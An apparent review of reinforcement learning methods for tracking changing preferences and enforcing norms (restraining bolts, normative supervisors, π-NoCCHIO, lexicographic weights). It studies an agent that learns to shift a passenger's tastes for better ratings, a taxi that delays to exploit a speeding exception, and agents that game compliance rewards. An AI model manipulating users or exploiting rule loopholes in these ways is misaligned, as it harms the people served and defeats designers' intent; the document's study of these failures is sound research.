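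The review also points out two failures that tests at the end of each task miss. In the first, performance on old tasks drops sharply just after a change and later recovers. An average may hide this drop, but it could be dangerous in a car whose passenger has just announced an emergency. In the second, the agent may still have the old policy intact but misidentify which objective applies, and so fail to recognise that it should use that policy again.

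### Being told of a change, or guessing

The methods described so far allow an agent to follow a change, but whether it should do so depends partly on how it learned of the change.

When a passenger says she is in a hurry, the agent has little to interpret and mainly has to check whether she has the right to make the change. She can give up her own comfort for the day, but she can't lower the weight on pedestrian safety.

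An agent that has to detect changes by itself must distinguish a new preference from a slip or a new situation. In the earlier model, where users sometimes pick the worse option, a user with a weight of 0.9 on the first objective should prefer (3, 1) to (1, 2) but picks (1, 2) about 15% of the time. A user with a weight of 0.1 picks it about 67% of the time. If the agent starts with a 1% probability that the user's weight has just dropped from 0.9 to 0.1, seeing the user pick (1, 2) once raises that probability to 4%, three times in a row to 45% and five times in a row to 94%. An agent that reacts to the first such choice will mostly be reacting to noise, but waiting for the fifth makes it useless in an emergency. Asking the user is quicker than inferring the change from repeated choices.

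The calculation also assumes that nothing else has changed. The passenger may be taking the slower road because of roadworks, or her brother may have borrowed the car. If the agent records a new preference in either case, it will serve her badly once the roadworks end or she gets the car back.

### Changes that the agent causes

An agent's actions may also change a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Carroll and colleagues, models this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, $\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$. The new element, $\Theta$, is the set of reward functions that a person might have. At any moment the person has one of them, $\theta$, and the same event can be good under one and bad under another. Carroll and colleagues argue that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence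 because the agent's actions can affect which $\theta$ comes next.

A small example shows how. A gentle ride is worth (0, 5) on speed and comfort, and a fast one (10, 0). A passenger starts with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, so she values a gentle ride at 4 and a fast one at 2. After two fast rides she gets used to the speed and her weights swap. From then on she values a fast ride at 8 and a gentle one at 1. The agent plans five rides:

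| Preferences used to score the rides | Always gentle | Always fast |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has during each ride | 20 | 2 + 2 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 |
| Those she had before the first ride | 20 | 10 |
| Those she has after the last ride | 20 | 40 |

If the agent's reward is a user's satisfaction with each ride as it happens, it does best by driving fast and changing her taste. It will learn this by trial and error, without anyone programming it to manipulate her, and her ratings will look excellent.

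The agent chose this taste for her because it is easy to satisfy, and would have done so whether or not it was good for her. Before the first ride, she would have turned the plan down. This makes the plan objectionable even though she ends up enjoying her rides more, and even though some people are glad of the tastes they acquire.

An obvious remedy is to score the future by her current preferences, as in the second row, where the gentle plan scores highest. The conditioned network of Abels and colleagues in effect does this. It computes the value of all later steps under the current weights, so a plan gains nothing from changing them. An agent that learns directly from satisfaction ratings lacks this protection. QSOM would lack it too if the agents' behaviour could affect the reward, though in the experiments the reward changed on a fixed schedule.

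With this remedy, however, an agent that can foresee a change in her preferences may gain by preventing it, for instance by never letting her find out that she enjoys speed. It would then block changes that come from her own development as well as those that come from manipulation.

Another remedy is to shorten the agent's planning horizon. The gentle plan is better over one or two rides, the plans tie at 12 over three, and the fast plan is better over four or more. A short horizon removes the reward for slow influence, but it also makes the agent worse at any task that needs foresight, such as managing a battery over a week. It also doesn't help if the influence increases the agent's reward immediately.

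The designer could instead score plans by the preferences the user would have developed without the agent. That would allow for natural change, such as a recovery from back pain. However, nobody can observe those preferences, and it is hard to say what life without the car would have been like for someone who travels in it every day.

Asking her first avoids some of these problems. The agent could explain that people who try fast rides often come to prefer them, and let her decide whether she wants that. This takes her some effort, and the wording of the question could influence her too. But she would know about the change and could refuse it.

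### Which changes should count

Influence on one passenger can spread to others. Harland and colleagues suggest updating the average user's preferences over time, so that the default for newcomers improves. Suppose every passenger in a fleet starts with a weight of 0.2 on speed, and fast rides have shifted 30% of them to 0.8. The average is now 0.38. A fast ride beats a gentle one at any weight above 1/3, so all newcomers get fast rides by default, and after two rides they too prefer speed. In the data, it would look as if society's values had changed and the fleet had adapted, when the fleet's own rides had caused the change.

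An agent should therefore not treat a shift that it may have caused as evidence of what people want. The designer can check by comparing passengers with similar people who don't use the fleet, or by asking passengers at home whether they are glad of the change. If they are, the agent has a reason to follow it. Otherwise, it should go back to the old weights, which it can do only if it hasn't forgotten how to act on them. Protection against forgetting therefore keeps changes reversible as well as improving efficiency.

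Changes without such influence can also be unwelcome, as when drivers in a town gradually begin to speed. In their 2024 review, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon say that agents should adapt to an evolving society, but they offer no test for telling a moral improvement from a decline. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin didn't need such a test because they decided themselves that equity would matter from step 2,000.

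Someone has to have the authority to make that decision, and who it should be depends on whom the change affects. A passenger can change the weight on her own comfort whenever she likes. A neighbourhood that shares electricity needs an agreed procedure before it gives equity more weight, because some households will be worse off. A town council can raise a speed limit, but passengers can't, however many of them consistently choose speed. So the car has to treat the limit as a rule that stays in force when passengers' preferences change.

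## What a norm is and how a learner registers a breach

A norm, such as a speed limit, is a rule that makes an act obligatory, forbidden or permitted, often under a condition. Norms describe how people or machines should behave, so it is always possible to break one. An agent that learns by trial and error can respect norms only if it receives a signal when it breaks one. Much of the research on norms in reinforcement learning is about how to build that signal.

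### The vocabulary of norms

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) write O for obligations, F for prohibitions and P for permissions, and put any condition after a vertical bar.

| Kind of norm | Everyday example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Drivers must carry a licence. | $O(\text{licence})$ |
| Prohibition | Cars must not exceed the speed limit. | $F(\text{speeding})$ |
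| Conditional norm | If the light is red, cars must stop. | $O(\text{stop} \mid \text{red})$ |
| Permission as exception | Cars must not stop on this road, but taxis may. | $P(\text{stop} \mid \text{taxi})$ |
| Obligation with a deadline | Whoever borrows a book must return it before the due date. | $O_{\text{due}}(\text{return} \mid \text{borrow})$ |
| Contrary-to-duty obligation | Drivers must not hit parked cars, but one who does must leave a phone number. | $O(\text{leave number} \mid \text{hit})$ |

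A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so $F(\alpha)$ means the same as $O(\neg\alpha)$. An obligation with a deadline can require an agent to achieve something before the deadline, like the borrower, or to maintain something until then, like a passenger who must wear a seat belt until the car stops. A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only once someone has broken another norm.

All these norms regulate behaviour, whereas constitutive norms define what counts as what. For example, in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing unless the person is the manager. Machines need such definitions because their sensors register positions and speeds, not theft. Alcaraz calls a norm activated when its condition holds and defeated when an exception applies. An agent violates a norm if it doesn't comply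 while the norm is activated and undefeated.

### Constraints, values and preferences

Engineers design a lift so that it cannot move with its doors open. This is a safety constraint, and if the lift moves anyway, it has malfunctioned. A norm, by contrast, applies to agents that are able to breach it. It stays in force after a breach, and the breach may create new duties, such as leaving a phone number for the person affected.

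An agent can satisfy values such as safety and comfort to different degrees, and can give up some of one to get more of another, but it either complies with a norm or breaks it. A car doing 51 in a 50 zone has broken the limit, no matter how comfortable the ride is. Preferences, unlike norms, belong to particular people, who can change them at will.

The same concern can take all four forms. A manufacturer might build a car that cannot steer within half a metre of a cyclist, the law might require a metre and a half, the owner might prefer two metres, and safety might be the value behind all three.

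### Why values may not be enough

Deschamps and colleagues give two reasons for the norm requirement: human drivers must be able to predict what a self-driving car will do, and an agent that only learns preferences does not account for the law. They also cite Pagallo (2016), who argues in *Even Angels Need the Rules* that values alone cannot coordinate AI agents.

Pagallo argues that even a nation of angels would need law to coordinate and cooperate, reversing Kant's remark that even a nation of devils could establish a state if they had understanding. He points out that Keith Abney, who recommends virtue ethics for robots, concedes that shared values become less effective as the group of people dealing with robots grows larger and more varied. Pagallo adds that some of the necessary rules must be legal, including what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called secondary rules, which allow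 people to create, change and abolish other rules. A single moral theory cannot replace the law either. Criminal liability often depends on intent, which a robot that judges only outcomes would ignore, while strict liability makes people pay for damage regardless of intent.

The premise about prediction holds for coordination problems. Two perfectly considerate drivers who meet on a narrow road can't work out from good character alone which side to pass on, because neither side is morally better and both drivers must follow the same rule. Agents that meet often could settle on one by trial and error, without writing it down, but strangers who meet once at high speed cannot. Obeying the written rule doesn't always make an agent predictable, though. Where everyone else drives 10 km/h over the limit, a car that keeps to it may surprise people. Prediction also explains only some norms. The ban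 on theft, for example, protects shopkeepers whether or not they can predict who will steal.

The premise about the law is true of the ethics bot, which by design covers only choices the law leaves open, but it isn't true of every preference learner. An agent that watches a law-abiding driver will learn mostly lawful driving, but it can't learn which habits are duties. Alcaraz raises this problem about earlier work that derives obligations from observed behaviour. A person who always pays in shops and always takes the lift to the tenth floor has two equally regular habits, but only paying is a norm. When that person is in a hurry and the lift is slow, an assistant may suggest the stairs, but it may not suggest leaving the shop without paying. So the premise holds in the weaker form that preferences can include lawful behaviour without the authority of the law.

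In 2005, Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach distinguished three ways to make a machine behave ethically. In a bottom-up approach, designers specify no duties, and the machine learns acceptable behaviour from experience. In a top-down approach, designers give the machine rules in advance. Hybrid approaches combine the two. Alcaraz finds top-down systems transparent and good at drawing conclusions, but weak in large, uncertain environments. Bottom-up systems cope with such environments, but nobody can say exactly what they have learned. Most of the methods below are hybrids, in which people write the norms and the agent learns how to act on them.

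### Why logic describes the breach instead of the duty

Linear temporal logic is a common language for stating what a machine should do over time. Its formulas are true or false of a whole run. $\Box p$ is true if $p$ holds at every step, $\Diamond p$ if $p$ holds at some step, and $p\,U\,q$ if $q$ eventually holds and $p$ holds at every step before that.

The formula $\Box(\text{red} \to \text{stop})$ describes what a car does, namely that it always stops at red lights, and not what it ought to do. If the car runs one red light, the formula becomes false, but the duty to stop was still in force, which is why the car did something wrong. The title of Guido Governatori's 2015 paper, *Thou shalt is not you will*, sums up the difference.

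Contrary-to-duty obligations make the problem worse. Suppose a designer writes the rules about parked cars as $\Box\neg\text{hit} \,\wedge\, \Box(\text{hit} \to \text{leave number})$. The formula is false whether a driver who hits a car leaves a number or flees, so it doesn't distinguish the better run from the worse one. Permissions are also a problem, because a taxi that is permitted to stop does nothing wrong whether it stops or drives on, so no run could falsify the permission.

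A breach, however, is an event that either happens or doesn't. A violation specification is a formula that becomes true exactly when someone breaks the norm, and temporal logic can express it easily:

| Norm | Violation specification |
|---|---|
| If $\beta$, do $\alpha$ | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge \neg\alpha)$ |
| Once $\beta$ happens, achieve $\alpha$ before the deadline $\delta$ | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\alpha \; U \; \delta))$ |
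| Once $\beta$ happens, maintain $\alpha$ until the deadline $\delta$ | $\Diamond(\beta \wedge (\neg\delta \; U \; \neg\alpha))$ |

The parked car example now requires two specifications, $\Diamond\,\text{hit}$ and $\Diamond(\text{hit} \wedge \neg\text{leave number})$. A driver who hits the car and leaves a number makes only the first true, while a driver who flees makes both true. For permissions, Neufeld and colleagues write an exception specification, which becomes true when someone does something normally forbidden under the conditions that permit it.

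Neufeld and colleagues took the idea of defining obligation in terms of violation from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in 1958 that an act is obligatory if omitting it necessarily leads to a violation.

### Normative restraining bolts, step by step

In *Star Wars*, owners attach a restraining bolt to a droid to keep it obedient. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (2018) turned this idea into a reinforcement learning technique. The bolt is a logical specification of desirable runs, separate from the agent, and the agent earns extra reward when it satisfies the specification. The bolt needs no model of the world or the agent, and it can track facts the agent cannot access, such as each person's age and what they have already received.

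The same three researchers at TU Wien introduced the normative restraining bolt in 2024, which uses violation specifications and penalties instead. One example of a norm is that once a passenger has boarded, a taxi must start the meter before it drives off.

1. The designer writes the violation specification, $\Diamond(\text{boards} \wedge (\neg\text{meter} \; U \; \text{drives off}))$.
2. A program translates the formula into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads what happens at each step and moves between a few states. Here there are three: "nothing owed", "meter owed" and "breach".
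3. The designer adds the automaton's state to the agent's state. If the taxi's own sensors don't show whether the meter is running, the moment of driving off looks the same to it with and without a breach. The automaton's state tells the two cases apart.
4. Whenever the automaton reaches "breach", the agent loses a penalty, and the automaton resets so that it can register the next breach.

With $N$ norms, the agent's reward at each step is

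$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \, B_i$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $r_i$ is the penalty for norm $i$, and $B_i$ is 1 if the agent breaks norm $i$ at this step and 0 otherwise. Suppose the taxi earns 10 for a ride, loses 1 for the time it takes to start the meter and pays a penalty of 5 for a breach. A run with two passengers could go like this:

| Step | What the taxi does | Automaton afterwards | Task reward | Penalty |
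|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lets in a passenger | meter owed | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | drives off | breach, reset to nothing owed | 10 | -5 |
| 3 | lets in another passenger | meter owed | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | starts the meter | nothing owed | -1 | 0 |
| 5 | drives off | nothing owed | 10 | 0 |

After the penalty, a ride without the meter earns 5 and a ride with it earns 9, so the taxi learns to start the meter. If the penalty had been 0.5, a ride without the meter would have earned 9.5, and the taxi would have learned to leave it off. With many norms and long runs, designers had to find large enough penalties by trial and error, until Neufeld and colleagues used an algorithm to compute them.

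They did this by treating the problem as multi-objective, with each norm as a separate objective that counts breaches and the penalties as weights. The agent learns separate values for each norm, so a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for every norm objective minimises the discounted number of breaches. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, a breach 20 steps from now counts for only 0.12 of a breach now, so two breaches then weigh less than one now. Alcaraz therefore recommends not discounting breaches in runs that are sure to end.

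Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on a simulated merchant who gathers wood and ore and carries them across a map to market. In one experiment, the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas, but he also had a contrary-to-duty obligation: if bandits attacked him in a dangerous area, he had to give up his goods instead of fighting. The researchers forced him to keep moving towards the market, which took him through a dangerous area. Despite this breach, he gave up his goods there as required and then avoided the next dangerous area.

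Another experiment tested a permission. The merchant was forbidden to cut wood, but from the fifteenth step he was allowed to if he had no wood. When he used the permission, he received a reward that cancelled the penalty. He passed the first tree, cut wood at the second, and then obeyed the ban again. These demonstrations used a small map, and Neufeld and colleagues say the method must be extended to neural networks before it can handle complex environments.

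### Why not reward compliance?

Rewarding an agent for obeying norms can lead it to behave differently than penalizing it for breaking them, because an agent complies with a conditional norm whenever the condition doesn't arise. Suppose a taxi gets 1 point for every step at which it complies with the rule about red lights, and 10 points for completing a trip, which ends the run. It earns 15 points if it completes the trip in 5 steps, but 60 if it circles a block without traffic lights for the 60 steps that the run allows. If it were penalized for violations instead, it would earn 10 points for the trip and none for circling.

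The designer could reward the taxi only when it stops at a red light, but the taxi would then have a reason to look for red lights. This scheme would be absurd for contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only after another norm has been broken, because a car rewarded for leaving its number after hitting a parked car could earn rewards by hitting parked cars.

An agent can also avoid penalties by not doing its job. The merchant's only route to market crossed a dangerous area. When the ban on dangerous areas was the only norm, he walked in circles near his home until time ran out, without breaking the norm or selling anything.

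### Blocking actions or judging them

A stricter approach is to use a shield, a program that engineers build from a temporal-logic specification and a simplified model of the environment to block any action that would lead to an unsafe state. Unlike an agent that learns from penalties, a shielded agent doesn't have to take a forbidden action to learn that it is forbidden. This is a strong reason to use a shield where a single breach would be disastrous. But the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy, and exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations are as hard to express in the specification as in any other formula that describes ideal behaviour.

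An early normative supervisor, from 2021, also filtered actions, but it used a logic made for norms. If every action was forbidden, it recommended the ones that violated the norms least. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) instead uses the supervisor to evaluate actions during training, without restricting them. The supervisor translates the current situation into facts and the norms into rules, some of which have exceptions. It then uses an automatic theorem prover to check whether these imply that the chosen action is forbidden. If they do, the agent receives a fixed penalty; otherwise it receives nothing. A multi-objective learner treats these penalties as a separate objective.

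The logic also handles constitutive norms, so designers don't have to list every forbidden situation. Neufeld tested this on a version of the video game Pac-Man in which the player must not eat ghosts, although eating them raises the score. Neufeld replaced the simple ban with a duty to be benevolent and a set of norms that define benevolence. The agent learned the same behaviour as under the ban, both when it weighted the two objectives and when it ranked them.

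The supervisor is better than a restraining bolt at determining what counts as a breach, but it records breaches less well. It imposes the same penalty whether an action breaks one norm or three. It also uses only the current state and action, so it can't enforce a deadline unless the state records what is due.

Alcaraz explains why evaluating actions can work better than filtering them. A filter checks only whether an action is allowed now, so it may let a taxi turn into a narrow lane that the taxi can leave only by driving over the pavement. An agent that has learned to predict breaches would foresee this one and avoid the lane. And when a filter leaves no permitted action, the agent has to choose among forbidden ones without having learned their consequences.

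### Judges that argue

The supervisor assumes that someone has already settled which exceptions apply. AJAR, a framework that Alcaraz and others published in 2023, works this out by argument. It assigns each moral value to a judge, a program that holds a list of arguments and a record of which arguments defeat which. After each action, the judge collects the arguments that fit the situation, discards the defeated ones and counts those that remain for and against the action. Its score is

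$$\frac{\text{pros}}{\text{pros} + \text{cons}}$$

or 1/2 if no arguments remain on either side. For example, "high gas emissions" counts against an action in the eyes of the sustainability judge. If it is the only argument, the score is 0. But if the device is rarely on, the neutral argument "not often activated" defeats it, and the score rises to 1/2.

AJAR then combines all the scores with the task reward. This suits values, which an agent may trade off against each other, but it doesn't suit norms, because a large enough reward can make up for a breach. The judges also work in isolation, so an argument available to one can't change the verdict of another.

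Alcaraz's 2026 thesis tries to solve both problems with an architecture called π-NoCCHIO. It combines AJAR's link between judge and learner, Neufeld's separate objective for breaches, and the stakeholders from an earlier system called Jiminy. Each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, has a model of its arguments, and all the models contribute to a single debate about each norm.

Suppose an autonomous taxi stops on a city road, where stopping is normally forbidden. The company's model contains the argument that taxis may stop to let customers in. The police's model contains the counterargument that there is a car park within 40 metres with at least ten free spaces. This defeats the company's argument, so the ban applies and the agent registers a breach. If there were no such car park, the stop would be lawful.

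The agent learns two values for every action, the reward and the number of breaches it can expect. In another example from the thesis, a customer is waiting at the roadside:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the car park at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive to the car park at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive to the car park at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

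The agent keeps only the actions with the fewest expected breaches and chooses the one with the highest reward, so it drives at 50. If it had subtracted a penalty of 30 for each breach, stopping on the road would have scored highest, at 70. Alcaraz rejects penalties of this kind because, if rewards have no limit, a large enough reward may always outweigh the penalty.

The stakeholder models are needed only during training. The company can remove them afterwards, which keeps its arguments confidential, and reconnect them after an accident to help investigators find out which norms applied.

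Alcaraz tested the architecture on a 10 × 10 grid with three norms, against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million training steps, the taxi earned a reward of 77 without a breach, close to the breach-free maximum of 79. In a variant with no penalty for waiting before the pick-up, it earned the maximum of 140.5, also without a breach. Unexpectedly, it did this by waiting until evening, when it would be allowed to speed. The ban on speeding had an exception for taxis that were running late, and the simulation treated a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening as late.

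Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and also proposes ways to limit it. The debate between stakeholders didn't help, because the arguments were correct. The taxi was late, but it had caused its own delay. A shield or a restraining bolt with the same exception would also have allowed this. The experiments compared only two versions of π-NoCCHIO, with arguments written by hand, so they don't show whether it outperforms simpler methods.

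### Is following rules good character?

A decent taxi driver wouldn't dawdle until evening to get an excuse for speeding. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that rule-based methods neglect the difference between obeying rules and having good character. Designers have to write rules in advance, so the rules often fail when a situation is ambiguous or circumstances change. Even where the rules work, an agent that obeys them doesn't necessarily acquire lasting habits. Ghasemi and Crowley want agents with virtues, which they understand as dispositions that persist when incentives, partners or contexts change.

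They propose to test for this directly, for example by reversing the incentives after training or by exchanging the agents it works with. An honest agent should remain honest when lying begins to pay. To develop such dispositions, they suggest learning from imperfect role models, giving each virtue its own objective, and penalising an agent for straying from a policy that designers have chosen as virtuous. In an existing method of this last kind, the agent maximises

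$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

where $R$ is the reward, $L$ measures how far the agent's choices differ from the virtuous policy, and $\lambda$ determines how much that matters.

Ghasemi and Crowley's proposal keeps some norms. Every action first passes a "Deontic Guard", a filter for non-negotiable safety rules, before a virtuous policy can take over. They also recommend temporal logic and shields for such rules. Their paper is a research agenda without experiments, so there is no evidence yet that trained virtues would hold up better than norms. Someone also has to choose the virtuous policy in advance, just as someone has to write the rules. If $\lambda$ is too low, a large reward will outweigh virtue as easily as it outweighs a penalty.

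Norms also help people who don't know the agent. A pedestrian who can't examine a car's dispositions can still see whether it stops at a red light, and a court can later establish whether it did. Even agents with excellent characters, such as Pagallo's angels, need to know which side of the road to drive on.

The criticism that rules are brittle is fair for a bare list of constraints but weaker for norms with conditions, exceptions and duties that apply after a breach, since these cover many cases in which a simple rule would fail. But someone has to foresee those cases, and every exception gives the agent a new way to avoid the norm. For example, a designer could close the taxi's loophole by ruling that lateness doesn't count if the taxi caused it. The taxi might then choose the most congested route, and the designer would need another rule to decide whether it had caused that delay too.

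## Putting norms ahead of the agent's goal

An agent that learns from penalties, like the taxi that had to start its meter, will obey a norm only if breaking it wouldn't increase its total reward. A designer who wants norms to come before the agent's goal can either work out how large the penalties have to be or use a learning method that ranks the objectives directly.

### How large a penalty must be

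Suppose a delivery robot has three policies to choose from. The fastest earns 10 points for its goal and breaks a norm twice per run. A more careful policy earns 9 points with one breach, and a compliant one earns 7 points with none. If each breach costs $p$ points, the policies score $10-2p$, $9-p$ and $7$:

| Penalty per breach | Fastest policy (10, 2) | Careful policy (9, 1) | Compliant policy (7, 0) |
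|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 7 |

The compliant policy comes out on top only if the penalty exceeds 2. Anything above 1.5 is enough to beat the fastest policy, but the careful policy is a tougher rival because it gains 2 points from a single breach. In general, the designer divides each rival's extra points by its extra breaches and sets the penalty above the highest result:

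$$p > \max_{\pi} \frac{G^{\pi} - G^{*}}{B^{\pi} - B^{*}}$$

Here $G$ is the value of the goal, $B$ is the expected number of breaches, and the star marks the compliant policy. For the robot, the two ratios are 3/2 and 2/1.

The penalty needed depends on the scale of the goal and the probability of a breach. If the designer counts the goal in cents instead of euros, the penalty has to rise from 2 to 200. If a shortcut earns one extra point and leads to a breach in one run out of 1,000, the penalty has to exceed 1/0.001, or 1,000, to deter the robot from using it.

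In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar acknowledge the problem of scale. They argue that designers need weights that provably put ethical behaviour first when an agent must never break a norm. For example, a robot sent to buy something must not steal it.

### Why a large enough penalty exists

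Putting the norm first means using a lexicographic order, which ranks policies by how few breaches they have and uses the goal only to break ties. But in a weighted sum, enough of one objective can always make up for a loss in another, so it isn't obvious that any penalty for breaches can reproduce a lexicographic order.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough ethical weight prevents any norm-breaking policy from scoring highest, provided the environment has finitely many states and actions and an ethical policy exists. If a norm-breaking policy scores highest at the current weight, a large enough increase will put it behind the ethical policies, and it will stay behind them at every higher weight. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. The largest increase that any norm-breaking one requires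 is therefore enough for all of them. Random mixtures of policies don't change this, because a mixture never scores higher than its best component.

With infinitely many policies, there may be no penalty large enough to put the norms first. For example, suppose a car gains $x$ points by exceeding the speed limit by any amount $x$, and the designer measures the breach as $x^2$. If each unit of breach carries a penalty of $p$, the car gains by speeding whenever $x > px^2$, or $x < 1/p$. Even with a penalty of 1,000, it gains by driving slightly too fast. The problem disappears if any excess counts as one full breach, as in a violation specification, and the gain from speeding is bounded.

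### Thresholds and slack

A designer may tolerate some breaches of a norm. Under a thresholded lexicographic order, all policies with, say, at most one breach count as equally good on the norm, and the agent chooses among them by how well they achieve its goal.

Some of these orders cannot be reproduced by any penalty, even with only three policies. Suppose the robot's careful policy earns 8 points instead of 9. With a threshold of one breach, it is still the best choice. A penalty $p$ selects it only if $8-p$ is greater than 7, which requires $p$ to be below 1, and also greater than $10-2p$, which requires $p$ to be above 2. Like the robot taxi that served both neighbourhoods, the careful policy is now on the Pareto front, but no weights select it.

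Thresholds also make learning harder. The robot must now take its past into account, because it may break the norm only if it has some of its allowance left. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) report that the few earlier learners for lexicographic tasks were heuristics without guarantees, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to such tasks. Some of these agents could not reach their goal. They suggest fixes and a new method, the Lexicographic Projection Algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly. They claim only that it has the potential to solve these problems.

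*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses slack instead of a fixed threshold. The definition starts with the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies and narrows it one objective at a time:

$$\Pi_{i+1} = \{\pi \in \Pi_i \mid \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_i} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \leq \epsilon_i\}$$

where $J_i$ is the value of a policy on the objective in question and $\epsilon_i$ is the slack, the loss that the designer will accept on it. With zero slack, this is the strict lexicographic order. Slack is measured from the best available policy, while a threshold is absolute. If every policy breaks the norm at least twice, none meets a threshold of one breach, but a slack of one allows up to three.

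Thresholds suit quantities that an agent can't reduce to zero. In 2021, Peter Vamplew and others used thresholded lexicographic ordering for low-impact agents, which should do their job without disturbing their surroundings more than necessary. Every useful act has some impact, so an agent that put minimal impact strictly first would do nothing. A threshold lets the designer decide how much impact is acceptable. The forum post *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes the same structure for alignment in general, in which the agent secures a set amount of alignment and only then maximises performance.

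With norms, however, a threshold allows the agent to break them up to a limit. A car that may run one red light per trip will do so whenever it saves time. If some violations are justified, it is better to write them into the norm as exceptions. The car could then cross a red light to let an ambulance through, but not to arrive earlier.

A tiny amount of slack is still useful for norms because agents work with estimates. If two actions never lead to a breach, the agent may estimate 0.001 breaches for one and 0.002 for the other. Under a strict order, it would choose the first because of this error, even if the second served its goal better. With a slack of 0.01, it would treat the two as equal on the norm and choose between them by its goal.

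### Ethical embedding for one value

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate a sufficient weight. Its method, ethical embedding, builds ethical rewards into the environment where an ordinary single-objective agent will learn.

They define a moral value as a set of norms together with a function $E_v$ that rates actions from -1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). The norms describe the minimum that morality requires. The ratings are there because some acts, such as charity, are good without being obligatory. Philosophers call such acts supererogatory. The norms and the ratings each produce a reward:

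- The normative reward $R_N$ is -1 for every norm the agent breaks, either by doing something forbidden or by failing to do something obligatory that it could have done.
- The evaluative reward $R_E$ is $\max(0, E_v)$, so it rewards praiseworthy acts. Blameworthy acts that no norm forbids get zero, which leaves the agent free to choose them.

The agent learns from the reward $R_0 + w_e(R_N + R_E)$, where $R_0$ is the reward for its own goal. The task is to find the smallest sufficient ethical weight $w_e$.

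Their example is the public civility game, in which an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking its path. It can throw the rubbish aside, which hurts another agent if it hits it, or it can take the time to carry the rubbish to a bin. It gets 20 points for arriving and loses 1 point for every other step. The ethical rewards are -1 for hitting the other agent and 1 for using the bin. The algorithm has three steps:

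1. It computes the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of positive weights.
2. It finds the policy with the highest ethical value in this set, and the runner-up.
3. It calculates the weight at which these two policies tie. Any higher weight will do.

The hull of the civility game contains three policies. Their values are low because the agent discounts future rewards heavily, with a discount factor of 0.7.

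| Policy | Value for the goal | Ethical value | Best if $w_e$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | -0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Take the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The last two policies tie when $0.59 + 0.24w_e = 1.43 + 0.12w_e$, which gives $w_e = 7$. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 7.1 and trained an agent with Q-learning, a basic single-objective algorithm. The agent settled on taking the rubbish to the bin within 1,500 episodes. With a weight of 6, it would have obeyed the norm but been less civil than it could be.

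The theorem behind the method assumes a finite environment and a learning algorithm that finds the best policy. It also assumes that ethical behaviour is possible, following the philosophical principle that "ought implies can". This last assumption is strong, because it requires a single policy that never breaks a norm and also earns as much praise as any policy could.

When an ambulance can reach more patients by breaking the speed limit, the most praiseworthy policy isn't compliant, so the assumption fails. Because $R_N$ and $R_E$ share one weight, the agent here will break norms to earn praise. If speeding loses 1 point in $R_N$ and earns 2 in $R_E$, it has the higher ethical reward, and raising $w_e$ makes it more attractive. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues exclude such cases, as well as dilemmas in which a value's norms contradict each other.

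### Ranking several values

The method handles only one value, while most people care about several. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) extends it to a ranked list of values and treats the agent's own goal as one of them, called achievement. In the paper's example, an autonomous vehicle pursues safety, achievement and comfort, and its ethical behaviour changes with their ranking.

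*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, an earlier workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), does not allow achievement to come first in the ranking, since the end doesn't justify the means. The ethical policy is the lexicographically best one, and the paper proves that suitable weights exist for any ranking in a finite environment. For two values, the weight on the higher one must exceed the largest ratio of gain to loss, as with the delivery robot. For three, one finds weights that put the lower two in the right order, treats their weighted sum as a single objective, and then finds a weight for the top value. The same step works for any number of values.

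To find the weights, the algorithm computes the convex hull, selects the ethical policy $\pi^*$ and solves a linear program, which means that it minimises a weighted sum under a list of linear conditions:

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi^*} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi^*} \geq \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{V}^{\pi} + \epsilon \;\text{ for every other policy } \pi \text{ in the hull}$$

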